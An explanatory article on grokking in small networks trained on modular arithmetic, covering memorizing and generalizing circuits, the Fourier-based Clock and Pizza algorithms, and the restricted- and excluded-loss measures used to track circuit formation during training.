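# Memorizing and generalizing circuits in neural networks trained on algorithmic tasks

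## What does it mean to memorize or to generalize on an algorithmic task?

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers train the network by running it on examples with known answers and changing the weights in many small steps to bring its outputs closer to those answers. They normally keep some examples out of training. Accuracy on these test examples indicates whether the network has learned something that also holds outside the training set.

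Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, draws the usual distinction between memorization, the rote storage of particular training examples, and generalization, the extraction of regularities that also give right answers on new data. Freeborn recounts a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained networks with millions of weights on randomly assigned labels. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly, yet networks of the same kind generalized well when the labels were real. So a network with enough capacity to memorize its whole training set may still generalize.

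Small arithmetic tasks are convenient for studying memorization and generalization. Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) reported in *Grokking* that small networks on such tasks can fit their training examples early, fail on all other examples for a very long time, and then start answering them correctly. They named this effect grokking. Researchers have since looked for the mechanisms in the weights that produce stored answers and computed ones, and have asked what makes one mechanism prevail over the other.

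### A task that fits in one table

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p, the modulus. On a clock face, where p = 12, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. With p = 113, the inputs run from 0 to 112, so the whole task is a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, each holding the one right answer for an ordered pair of inputs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a network on a random 30% of the cells, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest.

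The network receives the numbers as arbitrary symbols. Nothing in the input indicates that 5 lies between 4 and 6, and there are no digits to carry. The network can learn about a symbol only from the equations in which it appears. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in a Sudoku.

A network can get the training cells right with a lookup table or with the rule for addition mod p. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) illustrates the difference with p = 5 and a training set of 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table with three entries reproduces these sums but has no entry for 2 + 4. The rule reproduces them and also gives 2 + 4 = 1. At the size Nanda and colleagues used, the lookup table needs about 3,800 entries, one for each training pair, while the rule needs none.

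Finite tables also make it unusually clear whether a network has memorized or generalized, because a researcher can check every unseen input. A test set of photographs, by contrast, is only a sample, and nobody can write down the exact rule for what counts as a cat. Zhao adds that training and test cells come from the same table, so a failure on the test cells cannot come from a change in the kind of input.

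*Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, computes the best test accuracy any network could attain on addition tables over ten digits with 30 test cells. If the training data omit one whole row of the table, the ten cells in that row are provably unrecoverable, and the best attainable test accuracy is 71%. None of 144 runs, which covered several such splits and networks of 12,000 to 50 million weights, significantly exceeded the limit for its split. Knowing this limit helps researchers avoid misdiagnosing a network that fails because the training cells don't determine the answer.

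### Logits, loss and the size of the weights

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its input numbers and usually passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is one such sum together with its function. Nanda and colleagues used a one-layer transformer, a small version of the kind of network behind language models. It turns each input symbol into a list of 128 numbers (an embedding), combines the two lists in a step called attention, passes the result through 512 neurons, and outputs 113 scores, one for each possible answer.

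These scores are the logits. The network's answer is whichever candidate has the largest logit, and accuracy registers nothing else. Training works on a finer quantity, the cross-entropy loss. Write $o_y$ for the logit of answer $y$. The network's probability for the correct answer $y^*$, and the loss on that example, are

$$P(y^*) = \frac{e^{o_{y^*}}}{\sum_{y} e^{o_y}}, \qquad \text{loss} = -\ln P(y^*).$$

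The training loss is the average of this over all training examples.

Suppose the correct answer's logit exceeds each of the other 112 by the same margin $m$. The loss is then $\ln(1 + 112\,e^{-m})$. Accuracy is 100% at any positive margin, but the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from about 0.56 at a margin of 5 to about 0.005 at 10 and about 0.0000002 at 20, and it never reaches zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) prove more generally, in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, that once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying all its logits by any constant greater than one lowers the loss. This is why training keeps changing the weights long after training accuracy reaches 100%.

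The obvious way to get larger logits is to have larger weights. The standard measure of their overall size is the parameter norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Most experiments on grokking also apply weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights. Varma and colleagues write it as an extra term in the quantity that training minimizes:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{cross-entropy loss} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,(\text{parameter norm})^2,$$

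where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Cross-entropy pushes the logits up, weight decay pulls the weights down, and training settles where the two balance. Under that balance it matters how large a logit a mechanism produces for a given parameter norm, which Varma and colleagues call its efficiency.

Varma and colleagues use *circuit* for an internal mechanism by which a network works, and consider only circuits that lead all the way from inputs to logits. A circuit is a computation and need not have its own neurons, so two circuits can use the same weights and both contribute to the same logit. A memorizing circuit fits the training examples one by one, as a lookup table does, and gets other inputs right only by luck or symmetry. A generalizing circuit computes the rule behind the data, so it also works on unseen inputs.

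### What Power and colleagues saw

Power and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 weights, not counting the embeddings. Their tasks were tables for addition, subtraction, division and several polynomials modulo 97, and for products of permutations of five objects. For each run, they trained on a randomly chosen fraction of the equations and tested on the rest.

The best-known run is division modulo 97 with half the table used for training. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but test accuracy hardly changed until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. The team set this run up to exaggerate the delay by using no weight decay and allowing ten times their usual number of steps. But they describe late generalization as typical of all their operations when the training set was barely large enough for the network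 to generalize.

The gap between the training and test curves nearly disappeared with more data and grew quickly with less. For permutations, when 25 to 30% of the table was in the training set, removing another 1% of the data increased the median time to 99% test accuracy by 40 to 50%. Fitting the training set took between 1,000 and 10,000 steps throughout. Weight decay cut the data needed for generalization by more than half compared with most of the other adjustments tested.

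On some tables, the network did not generalize within its step limit. One was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, where it only memorized the training cells, even when they made up 95% of the table.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, repeated the experiment on addition modulo 97, training on 20% of the 9,409 pairs. In their baseline run, training accuracy reached 100% at step 1,000 and test accuracy passed 99% at step 33,000. During the long plateau in between, test accuracy was about 19.9%. Guessing among 97 answers would succeed only about 1% of the time, although they call the plateau accuracy near chance.

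Memorization probably explains the difference. Their network first sums the embeddings of the two inputs, so it gives the same answer to 3 + 8 and 8 + 3, and memorizing one pair also gives it the answer to the reversed pair. When a fifth of the table is used for training, about a fifth of the test pairs are reversed training pairs. A network can therefore score 20% on unseen pairs without having learned how to add. Varma and colleagues mention in a footnote that memorization can ignore the order of the inputs, but set this aside because it doesn't affect their analysis.

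The length of the delay also varies widely between runs. Manir and Rupa trained the same two-layer network from five random starting points. Four runs generalized, with delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and one had not generalized when training stopped at step 400,000. Ootani reports that changing only the floating-point environment (how the hardware and software round numbers) reverses the outcome for 16 to 19% of starting points, although the overall success rate stays the same. Claims about what speeds up or prevents grokking therefore need many runs.

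The delay before generalization can also depend on how the network is initialized, even when the task stays the same. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) describes networks trained on addition modulo 113 with identical data, architecture and regularization, but with initial weights multiplied by different factors. With small factors, the networks learned steadily. As the factor increased, they shifted smoothly to delayed generalization, which began at a factor of roughly 0.4. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) says it is still an open research question what determines the length of the delay, and warns that similar learning curves can have different causes.

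### Why accuracy cannot settle the matter

In Manir and Rupa's run, training accuracy is 100% at step 10,000. This does not show whether the network stored 1,882 answers, computed the sum, or had two circuits both contributing to the logits, because stored and computed answers are the same on training pairs.

Test accuracy helps more, but it depends only on which logit is largest. Zhao gives the example of a network whose probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test input. Its test accuracy can remain at zero if one wrong answer stays slightly more probable. A generalizing circuit could be partly formed, or fully formed but outweighed by the rest of the network, and the accuracy curve would still be flat.

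That leaves the weights themselves, and here it pays to know the rule in advance. Take one neuron in the first layer and list its weight for each of the p possible input numbers, giving a row $w(0), w(1), \dots, w(p-1)$. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites such a row as a sum of waves:

$$w(a) = c_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\left[\alpha_k \cos\frac{2\pi k a}{p} + \beta_k \sin\frac{2\pi k a}{p}\right].$$

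The wave with frequency $k$ completes $k$ full cycles as $a$ runs once through the table, and $\sqrt{\alpha_k^2+\beta_k^2}$ measures how much of that wave the row contains. For p = 113 there are 56 frequencies and 113 coefficients, so the transform loses no information. A row of random numbers spreads over all the frequencies, whereas a row that repeats regularly is concentrated on a few.

Waves suit modular addition because both wrap around. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives an explicit formula for weights that solve the task in a two-layer network. Each neuron's input weights follow cosine waves, and the solution gets more accurate as the number of neurons grows. Researchers can compare trained weights with this formula. *To grok or not to grok* (2023) plots a row of weights from a network trained modulo 97, before and after grokking, and the row ends up periodic. *Grokking Modular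 Polynomials* (2024) also finds periodic weights in a network that had grokked sums of four numbers. The match with the formula is only qualitative because the waves in trained networks are approximate. Nanda and colleagues went further and recovered a complete trigonometric algorithm from the weights of their transformer.

For memorization there is no such formula to compare against. Varma and colleagues write that they do not understand the algorithm behind it.

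## How does the generalizing circuit do modular addition?

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found in their transformer treats addition as rotation. The numbers 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. To add b to a, the algorithm starts at a and rotates by the angle from 0 to b. A full turn returns to the same number, so sums that differ by p land in the same place and taking the remainder needs no separate step.

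The numbers can also be arranged around the circle in other orders. If each number is k places after the previous one, the circle has frequency k, and adding 1 rotates by the angle $\omega_k = 2\pi k/p$. When p is prime, as 113 is, every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 gives each number its own place, and addition still works as rotation.

### The steps of the algorithm

1. The embedding turns a into the pair $C_a = \cos(\omega_k a)$ and $S_a = \sin(\omega_k a)$, which is its position on the circle, and does the same for b. It does this for a handful of frequencies at once.
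2. The attention step and the neurons multiply these values and combine the products by two identities from school trigonometry:

$$C_{a+b} = C_a C_b - S_a S_b,$$
$$S_{a+b} = S_a C_b + C_a S_b.$$

3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute

$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)) = C_{a+b}\,C_c + S_{a+b}\,S_c.$$

The values $C_c$ and $S_c$ are fixed for each c, so they can be weights, and a weighted sum is enough.

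4. The logit for c adds up the results over the frequencies, each with some positive strength $A_k$:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k A_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}.$$

Every cosine in this sum reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

The multiplication in step 2 is the difficult part, because no weighted sum of $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and $\cos(\omega_k b)$ with fixed weights equals their product. But an attention head (one of several parallel copies of the attention step) outputs a weighted average of values computed from the two numbers, and the weights also depend on the numbers. Let x = $\cos(\omega_k a)$ and y = $\cos(\omega_k b)$, and suppose the head gives x the weight ½ + γ(x − y) and y the rest. Its output is then ½(x + y) + γ(x − y)². Expanding the square gives a −2xy term, which contains the product used in the identity.

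### How Nanda and colleagues identified each step

In the Fourier transform of the 113 embedded numbers, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had a noticeable size. The later layers made significant use of five of them (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), which are the network's key frequencies. Addition modulo 113 does not favor these five over the others. Four more runs from different random starting points ended with three or four key frequencies each, and one of those runs used only 40, 44 and 53.

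To study the multiplication, the team examined the four attention heads. In each head, the attention weight follows a wave of a single frequency in a and in b, as in the example above. This formula explains 98 to 99% of the variance in the weight across all input pairs. Two of the heads multiply waves, while the other two mainly make the embedded waves larger. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a mixture of waves of one frequency and products of two such waves explains over 85% of the variance in the neuron's output.

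The weights between the neurons and the logits are even more regular. Ten patterns, a cosine and a sine over the candidate answers for each key frequency, reproduce them with an error below 0.55%. Each pattern takes its strength from one particular weighted sum of neurons. If the algorithm is right, that sum has to be a multiple of $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$. For the cosine at frequency 14, it came out as

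$$44.6\cos(\omega_{14} a)\cos(\omega_{14} b) - 43.6\sin(\omega_{14} a)\sin(\omega_{14} b),$$

which is close to the identity in step 2 multiplied by 44. Across the ten patterns, the predicted function explains 93 to 98% of the variance. The final formula, a sum of five cosines, explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

Nanda and colleagues also edited the network and measured its loss on test pairs, because a good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on the fitted part. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The loss halved when they kept only the part of the neurons' output that feeds the ten patterns. Removing only that part raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability. Together, these results are strong evidence that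 this network uses the algorithm. The team also used such removals to measure progress during training.

### Why one frequency is not enough

One frequency already ranks the right answer first. What several frequencies add is a larger gap to the runner-up, and with it a lower loss. A small modulus is enough to show the effect. Take p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4. The right answer is 2, and the frequencies are 1, 2 and 3. The scores, with every strength set to 1, are:

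| Candidate c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the nearest wrong answers score 0.62, a margin of 0.38. With all three frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores −0.5, a margin of 3.5. The margin grows because the waves all peak at the right answer and largely cancel everywhere else. The greater total strength of three waves explains only part of the gain. If each wave had a third of the strength, the margin would still be about 1.17, three times the margin from one full-strength wave.

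The problem gets worse as p grows, because the points on the circle get closer together. At p = 113 and frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 is one place short of a full turn. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. When the five key frequencies have equal strengths, its total score is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

### An explicit solution for two layers

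Without attention, a network needs another way to multiply, and squaring is a convenient one, since (x + y)² contains 2xy. The two-layer formula that Andrey Gromov gives in *Grokking modular arithmetic* uses neurons that square their input (a quadratic activation). A neuron with frequency k has one weight for each value of a, one for each value of b and one for each candidate answer c:

$$u(a) = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}a + \varphi_1\right),\quad v(b) = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}b + \varphi_2\right),\quad w(c) = \cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}c + \varphi_3\right).$$

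The phases $\varphi_1$, $\varphi_2$ and $\varphi_3$ set where each wave starts. The first two are random and differ from neuron to neuron. The third has to satisfy the phase condition

$$\varphi_1 + \varphi_2 = \varphi_3.$$

To see what the condition does, write x, y and z for the three angles inside the cosines. The neuron squares cos x + cos y, which gives

$$(\cos x + \cos y)^2 = 1 + \tfrac12\cos 2x + \tfrac12\cos 2y + \cos(x+y) + \cos(x-y).$$

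The output weight multiplies all of this by cos z. The term cos(x + y) then becomes ½cos(x + y − z) + ½cos(x + y + z). The phases cancel in x + y − z, so the first term equals ½cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). This is the wave from step 4 of the transformer's algorithm, and every neuron of the same frequency contributes an identical copy.

All the other terms keep a random phase. The term cos(x − y), for example, leaves waves with phases of 2φ₁ and −2φ₂. In a network with N neurons, the wanted terms add up to N/2 at the right answer, while the sum of the unwanted terms typically grows only like the square root of N, so the unwanted terms matter less as the network gets wider. Extra neurons improve this cancellation by supplying more copies of the same frequencies with different phases. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) describes the formula as implementing the Fourier algorithm in the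 limit of infinite width.

Trained networks come close to this solution. Gromov measured φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ and found that the values clustered strongly around zero. Training also adjusts the phases so that the unwanted terms cancel better than they would with random phases. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the same phase condition in networks with ReLU neurons, which replace negative inputs with zero. They trained these networks partly on wrong labels, and the condition held for each neuron's strongest frequency. When they replaced ReLU with squaring after training, test accuracy stayed the same or rose.

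### Why training would prefer waves

Other weights can also fit the whole table, including weights with no periodic structure. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why training still produces waves. They define a network's margin as the gap between the right answer's logit and the highest wrong one, at the input pair where this gap is smallest. Scaling up the weights is enough to increase the margin, so the paper compares networks with the same parameter norm. An earlier theorem connects the margin to training by showing that, as the penalty on the weights approaches zero, the margin of the network with the lowest total loss approaches the largest possible for its norm.

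The result holds for two-layer networks with quadratic activation and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. In any such network with the largest possible margin on the full addition table, every active neuron has the form given above, with a single frequency and phases that satisfy φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. Every frequency from 1 to (p − 1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. The proof constructs a network of 4(p − 1) neurons that attains this margin and is a special case of Gromov's scheme. For p = 113, this network has 448 neurons, or eight per frequency on average.

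The preference for a single frequency comes from how a neuron's contribution depends on its weights. Averaged over all input pairs, a neuron adds to the margin an amount proportional to

$$\sum_{j \neq 0} \hat u(j)\,\hat v(j)\,\hat w(-j),$$

where $\hat u(j)$ is the strength of frequency j in the weights u, and likewise for v and w. The norm limits the sum of the squared strengths. Suppose a neuron splits its weight evenly between two frequencies. Each of the three strengths drops to 0.71 of its former value, so each product drops to 0.35, and the two products together reach only 0.71 of what one frequency would have given. Concentrating everything on one frequency is best.

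The theorem describes the best possible network but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It also assumes training on the whole table, so it doesn't address unseen cells, and it measures the weights with an unusual norm that adds up the cubes of the neurons' sizes. The experiments suggest that these assumptions aren't essential. With squaring neurons and a penalty on that norm, trained networks approached the theoretical maximum, and nearly every neuron had a single frequency. With ReLU neurons and an ordinary penalty on squared weights, the strongest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of a neuron's power (the sum of its frequencies' squared strengths). However, the theorem's best network uses all 56 frequencies at p = 113, but Nanda's transformer used only five.

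### Clock and pizza

Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether all grokked networks use trigonometric identities in the same way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents these identities as what analysis of such networks recovers. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59. They found that a standard transformer used the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues, and called it the Clock. They then fixed the attention weights so that both numbers always got equal weight, which prevented attention from doing multiplication. The network still put the numbers on circles and learned the task, but it combined them with a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

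A Pizza network takes the midpoint between the positions of a and b on the circle. By trigonometry, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\cdot\left(\cos\frac{\omega_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{\omega_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

The second factor depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the center. The lines for the different answers cut the circle into slices. Because the first factor can be negative, a midpoint can fall on either side of the center, and the network has to ignore which side it is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons produce easily, and with the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, which also doubles the half-angle. The resulting logit for each circle is

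$$\left|\cos\frac{\omega_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c)),$$

while the Clock's logit is the second factor alone.

The extra factor is a weakness because, when a and b lie almost opposite each other on a circle, their midpoint is close to the center and all the logits for that circle are close to zero. Other frequencies can compensate, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only some of the circles in the embedding. The Pizza network got 32.8% of answers right with one circle and 91.4% with three, whereas the Clock network got 100% with three.

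The factor also makes it possible to identify a network's algorithm from its outputs. The right answer's logit depends strongly on a − b in the Pizza network, as the Pizza formula predicts, but hardly at all in the Clock network. When only one circle is left in the embedding, the Pizza formula explains 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's logits, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Networks shifted from Pizza to Clock as their attention weights were allowed to depend more freely on the input, and wider networks needed more of this freedom before they switched. Some networks may use both algorithms, with some circles used for Clock and others for Pizza.

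Many networks fit neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6 to 12% of those with two to four layers passed a strict test for circular embeddings. In others, the embeddings formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that these variants all carry out the same abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one find a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers (a coset), and 10 is the only number in that range that is in both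 sets.

A prime modulus has no such factors, but a wave can still group its numbers approximately. With modulus 66, a wave of frequency 11 has exactly the same value at numbers that are 6 apart, because a step of 6 moves it 11 × 6 / 66 = 1 full turn. A neuron with this frequency therefore responds to remainders modulo 6. With modulus 67, the same step falls 1/67 short of a full turn, so numbers that are 6 apart get almost the same value. McCracken and colleagues call a chain of such near-equivalent numbers an approximate coset. They prove that a ReLU neuron whose weights follow a single wave is active only when the right answer lies in a particular approximate coset. Neurons of several frequencies together narrow down the answer.

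This view also gives an estimate of how many frequencies a network needs. If the frequencies are random, a number proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough for a decent margin. For a modulus of 113, their inequality implies that four random frequencies have at least an even chance of making the right answer outscore every wrong one by more than 10% of the maximum score. The networks that Nanda and colleagues studied had three to five frequencies. McCracken and colleagues trained Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention over a wide range of moduli, and in all three types the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus.

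They also found that networks with one hidden layer learn all the frequencies when they receive the numbers directly, and that adding either a trainable embedding or another layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful. This accounts for the difference between the two-layer networks and the transformer, which uses only five frequencies, but they don't know why the additions have this effect.

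If every neuron follows a single wave, the approximate cosets follow by proof, so the evidence for them depends on how well single waves describe the neurons. Single waves describe first-layer neurons well, since replacing those neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy under a wide range of training settings. Later layers of deeper transformers needed additional terms that depend directly on a + b. The looping curves reported by Zhong and colleagues are not necessarily counterexamples, since waves of different frequencies together can trace such curves. But the common plan doesn't specify how a network combines its waves, and the Clock and the Pizza combine them differently, with different logits and different weak spots. Whether "the algorithm" refers to the common plan or to the more specific Clock and Pizza depends on how much detail the description is supposed to include.

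### Where the frequencies come from

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives a lottery ticket account of how training produces the waves. Each neuron's random initial weights contain a little of every frequency, and they determine which frequency the neuron ends up with.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data instead of assuming them. For a fixed a, the right answer is b shifted by a places around the circle. Waves are the patterns that a shift leaves unchanged except for their phase. As long as the weights are small, the main part of the training update depends on the data only through these shifts, so each frequency in a neuron develops independently of the others. For one frequency, let U, V and W be its strengths in the weights for a, for b and for the answer. Once the phases line up, the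 equations are approximately

$$\frac{dU}{dt} = C\,VW - \lambda U, \qquad \frac{dV}{dt} = C\,UW - \lambda V, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = C\,UV - \lambda W,$$

where C is a constant and λ is the strength of weight decay. If all three strengths equal S, they grow only if S is larger than λ/C. Above that threshold, growth accelerates, because doubling S quadruples the first term and only doubles the second. A frequency with a small initial lead therefore outruns the others in its neuron, while neurons that start below the threshold for every frequency shrink toward zero. The equations also drive the phases toward Gromov's condition.

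In Wang and colleagues' experiments, most neurons did shrink, and the few that grew were dominated by one frequency. Their derivation assumes small initial weights and training on the full, correct table. Training on part of the table, or with some wrong labels, adds random errors, and Wang and colleagues give a bound on the size of these errors. The derivation also fits the five runs by Nanda and colleagues, in which the same task led to different key frequencies from different random starts.

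## What shows that both circuits are present in the same weights?

Researchers can also use the waves in a trained network to study how it developed during training. Nanda and colleagues had saved copies of their transformer's weights (checkpoints) as it trained. Once they knew the finished network's five key frequencies, they measured how well each checkpoint did with only those frequencies and how well it did without them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* says researchers typically build progress measures this way, deriving them from the finished mechanism and then applying them to earlier checkpoints. It says this has been demonstrated most completely for grokking.

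### Restricted loss and excluded loss

Both measurements start from the logits. For one candidate answer c, the logits for all input pairs (a, b) form a table of 113 × 113 = 12,769 numbers. A Fourier transform in a and b together rewrites this table as a sum of 12,769 components, most of which are a wave in a multiplied by a wave in b. The generalizing circuit uses only four of these components for each key frequency. They are the products of a sine or cosine in a with a sine or cosine in b, and they are enough to build $\cos(\omega_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(\omega_k(a+b))$. With five key frequencies, the circuit uses 20 components.

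The logits therefore split exactly into two parts:

$$\text{logits} = \underbrace{\text{waves in } a+b \text{ at the key frequencies}}_{\text{key part}} + \text{remainder}.$$

Nanda and colleagues compute the restricted loss after setting everything except the key frequencies and a constant term to zero. They compute the excluded loss after deleting only the key frequencies. They measure the excluded loss on the training pairs because memorized answers don't help on any other pairs.

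The excluded loss assumes that a memorizing network's logits spread over all 12,769 components, since nothing about a lookup table favors five particular frequencies. The key frequencies account for just 20 of those components, or 0.16%, so deleting them should barely affect a network that has stored its answers, but it should ruin the output of one that computes them. A purely memorizing network thus has a low excluded loss and a high restricted loss, and a purely generalizing network has the reverse. If both losses are well below 4.73, the loss from uniform guessing, stored and computed answers are both contributing to the output.

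In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Nanda and Lieberum (2022) computed the restricted loss, which they called trig loss, separately on training pairs and test pairs. The two curves were almost identical. If the key part contained stored answers, its loss would be lower on the training pairs.

The restricted loss is better evidence of a generalizing circuit than the accuracy of the key part. Keeping only waves in a + b averages the logits over all pairs with the same sum, and even a pure lookup table would leave a trace. With 30% of the table stored and five of the 56 frequencies kept, the right answer would retain about 0.3 × 10/113, or 2.7%, of its stored logit. That is too little to reduce the loss much, but it could be enough to rank the right answer first. A large drop in restricted loss requires a larger margin than this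 trace could supply.

### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues divide the training of their main network into three phases. Each training step used all the training pairs, so one step is also one epoch (a full pass through the training data).

| | Memorization | Circuit formation | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 0–1,400 | 1,400–9,400 | 9,400–14,000 |
| Training loss | falls | flat | low |
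| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | rises | falls | falls sharply |

In the first 1,400 steps, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting the training pairs without the frequencies it will use later.

The main evidence for two circuits comes from the middle phase. For 8,000 steps, the ordinary training and test curves hardly move, but excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall. The network still gets every training pair right, but a growing share of that performance depends on the key frequencies. By step 7,000, about 2,000 steps before test loss drops, the embedding is already visibly concentrated on a few frequencies.

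During cleanup, the weights shrink quickly and the remaining parts of the network become more concentrated on the key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay removing a memorizing circuit that the network no longer needs. Other researchers have since objected to this explanation.

The phases overlap. Restricted loss is still falling during cleanup, and Nanda and Lieberum place the fastest growth of the generalizing circuit between steps 8,000 and 12,000 and the removal of the memorized part between steps 9,000 and 13,000. So the generalizing circuit was well developed, but not finished, before test accuracy rose.

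Four more runs with different random starting points went through the same phases. All five runs had finished memorizing by about step 1,400, but the timing of the later phases varied. At the end of training, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss in the four extra runs to between 6.5 and 11, which is worse than uniform guessing. Deleting everything except the key frequencies lowered their test loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

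That last improvement means the remainder still slightly hurt performance on unseen pairs after grokking, though it also still helped on the training pairs. Nanda and Lieberum point out that the finished network's training loss is a little lower than its test loss, although the key part does equally well on both. The difference must come from the remainder, which they take to be what is left of the memorizing circuit.

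A weakness of the method is that it relies on hindsight, because the researcher picks the frequencies the final network uses and then looks for their growth. Nanda and colleagues therefore also tried a version that needs no knowledge of the final network. They deleted each of the 56 frequencies in turn and took the largest resulting loss. The two versions produced broadly similar curves. Neither predicts when a network will grok.

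### How gradual growth produces a sudden rise

A growing circuit doesn't change test accuracy until it makes the right answer's logit the largest. Varma and colleagues use a simple model that makes this effect easy to calculate, in which the logits are a weighted sum of two fixed tables. One table is right on every pair, and the other is right on the training pairs but confidently wrong on unseen ones.

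Suppose there are 113 possible answers. The generalizing table adds G to the logit of the right answer. The memorizing table adds M to the stored answer on a training pair, and to some wrong answer on an unseen pair. All other logits are zero. Now let G grow while M shrinks, with a constant total of 10:

| M | G | Training loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Test loss | Unseen pairs right? |
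|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 4.73 | 10.0 | no |
| 8 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 2.78 | 6.0 | no |
| 6 | 4 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 2.3 | no |
| 4 | 6 | 0.005 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 0.34 | yes |
| 2 | 8 | 0.005 | 2.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 | yes |
| 0 | 10 | 0.005 | 4.73 | 0.005 | 0.005 | yes |

G grows by the same amount in every row, but test accuracy jumps from 0 to 100% between the third row and the fourth. In a real network, different pairs would cross over at slightly different times, so accuracy would rise along a steep curve instead of jumping. Training loss stays constant because both tables support the same answer on training pairs.

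The model's test loss falls from the start, while the transformer's stayed flat until about step 9,400. This is probably because the remainder of the transformer's logits was still large and wrong on unseen pairs throughout circuit formation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on the work of Nanda and colleagues, likewise says that "noise" from the memorized algorithm heavily hampers the general one, and that grokking comes once the general one can compete.

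The gradual growth is also evidence against an earlier idea about grokking. In that account, a network that has fitted its training data drifts at random among equally good solutions until it happens to find one that generalizes. Nanda and Lieberum argue that a random walk would not produce steady progress toward the final circuit thousands of steps in advance.

Traces of the rule may be present even earlier. In the single-author preprint *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 97 and examined them when training accuracy first reached 99%, while test accuracy was still 0%. For each neuron, he found the strongest frequency in its weights and the phase of that wave in the weights for a, for b and for the answer. He then replaced the weights with perfect waves of the same frequency and phases, all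 equally strong. The rebuilt networks got 85% of unseen pairs right on average over 15 runs. When he applied the same procedure to random weights, accuracy was about 1 in 97, as expected from guessing.

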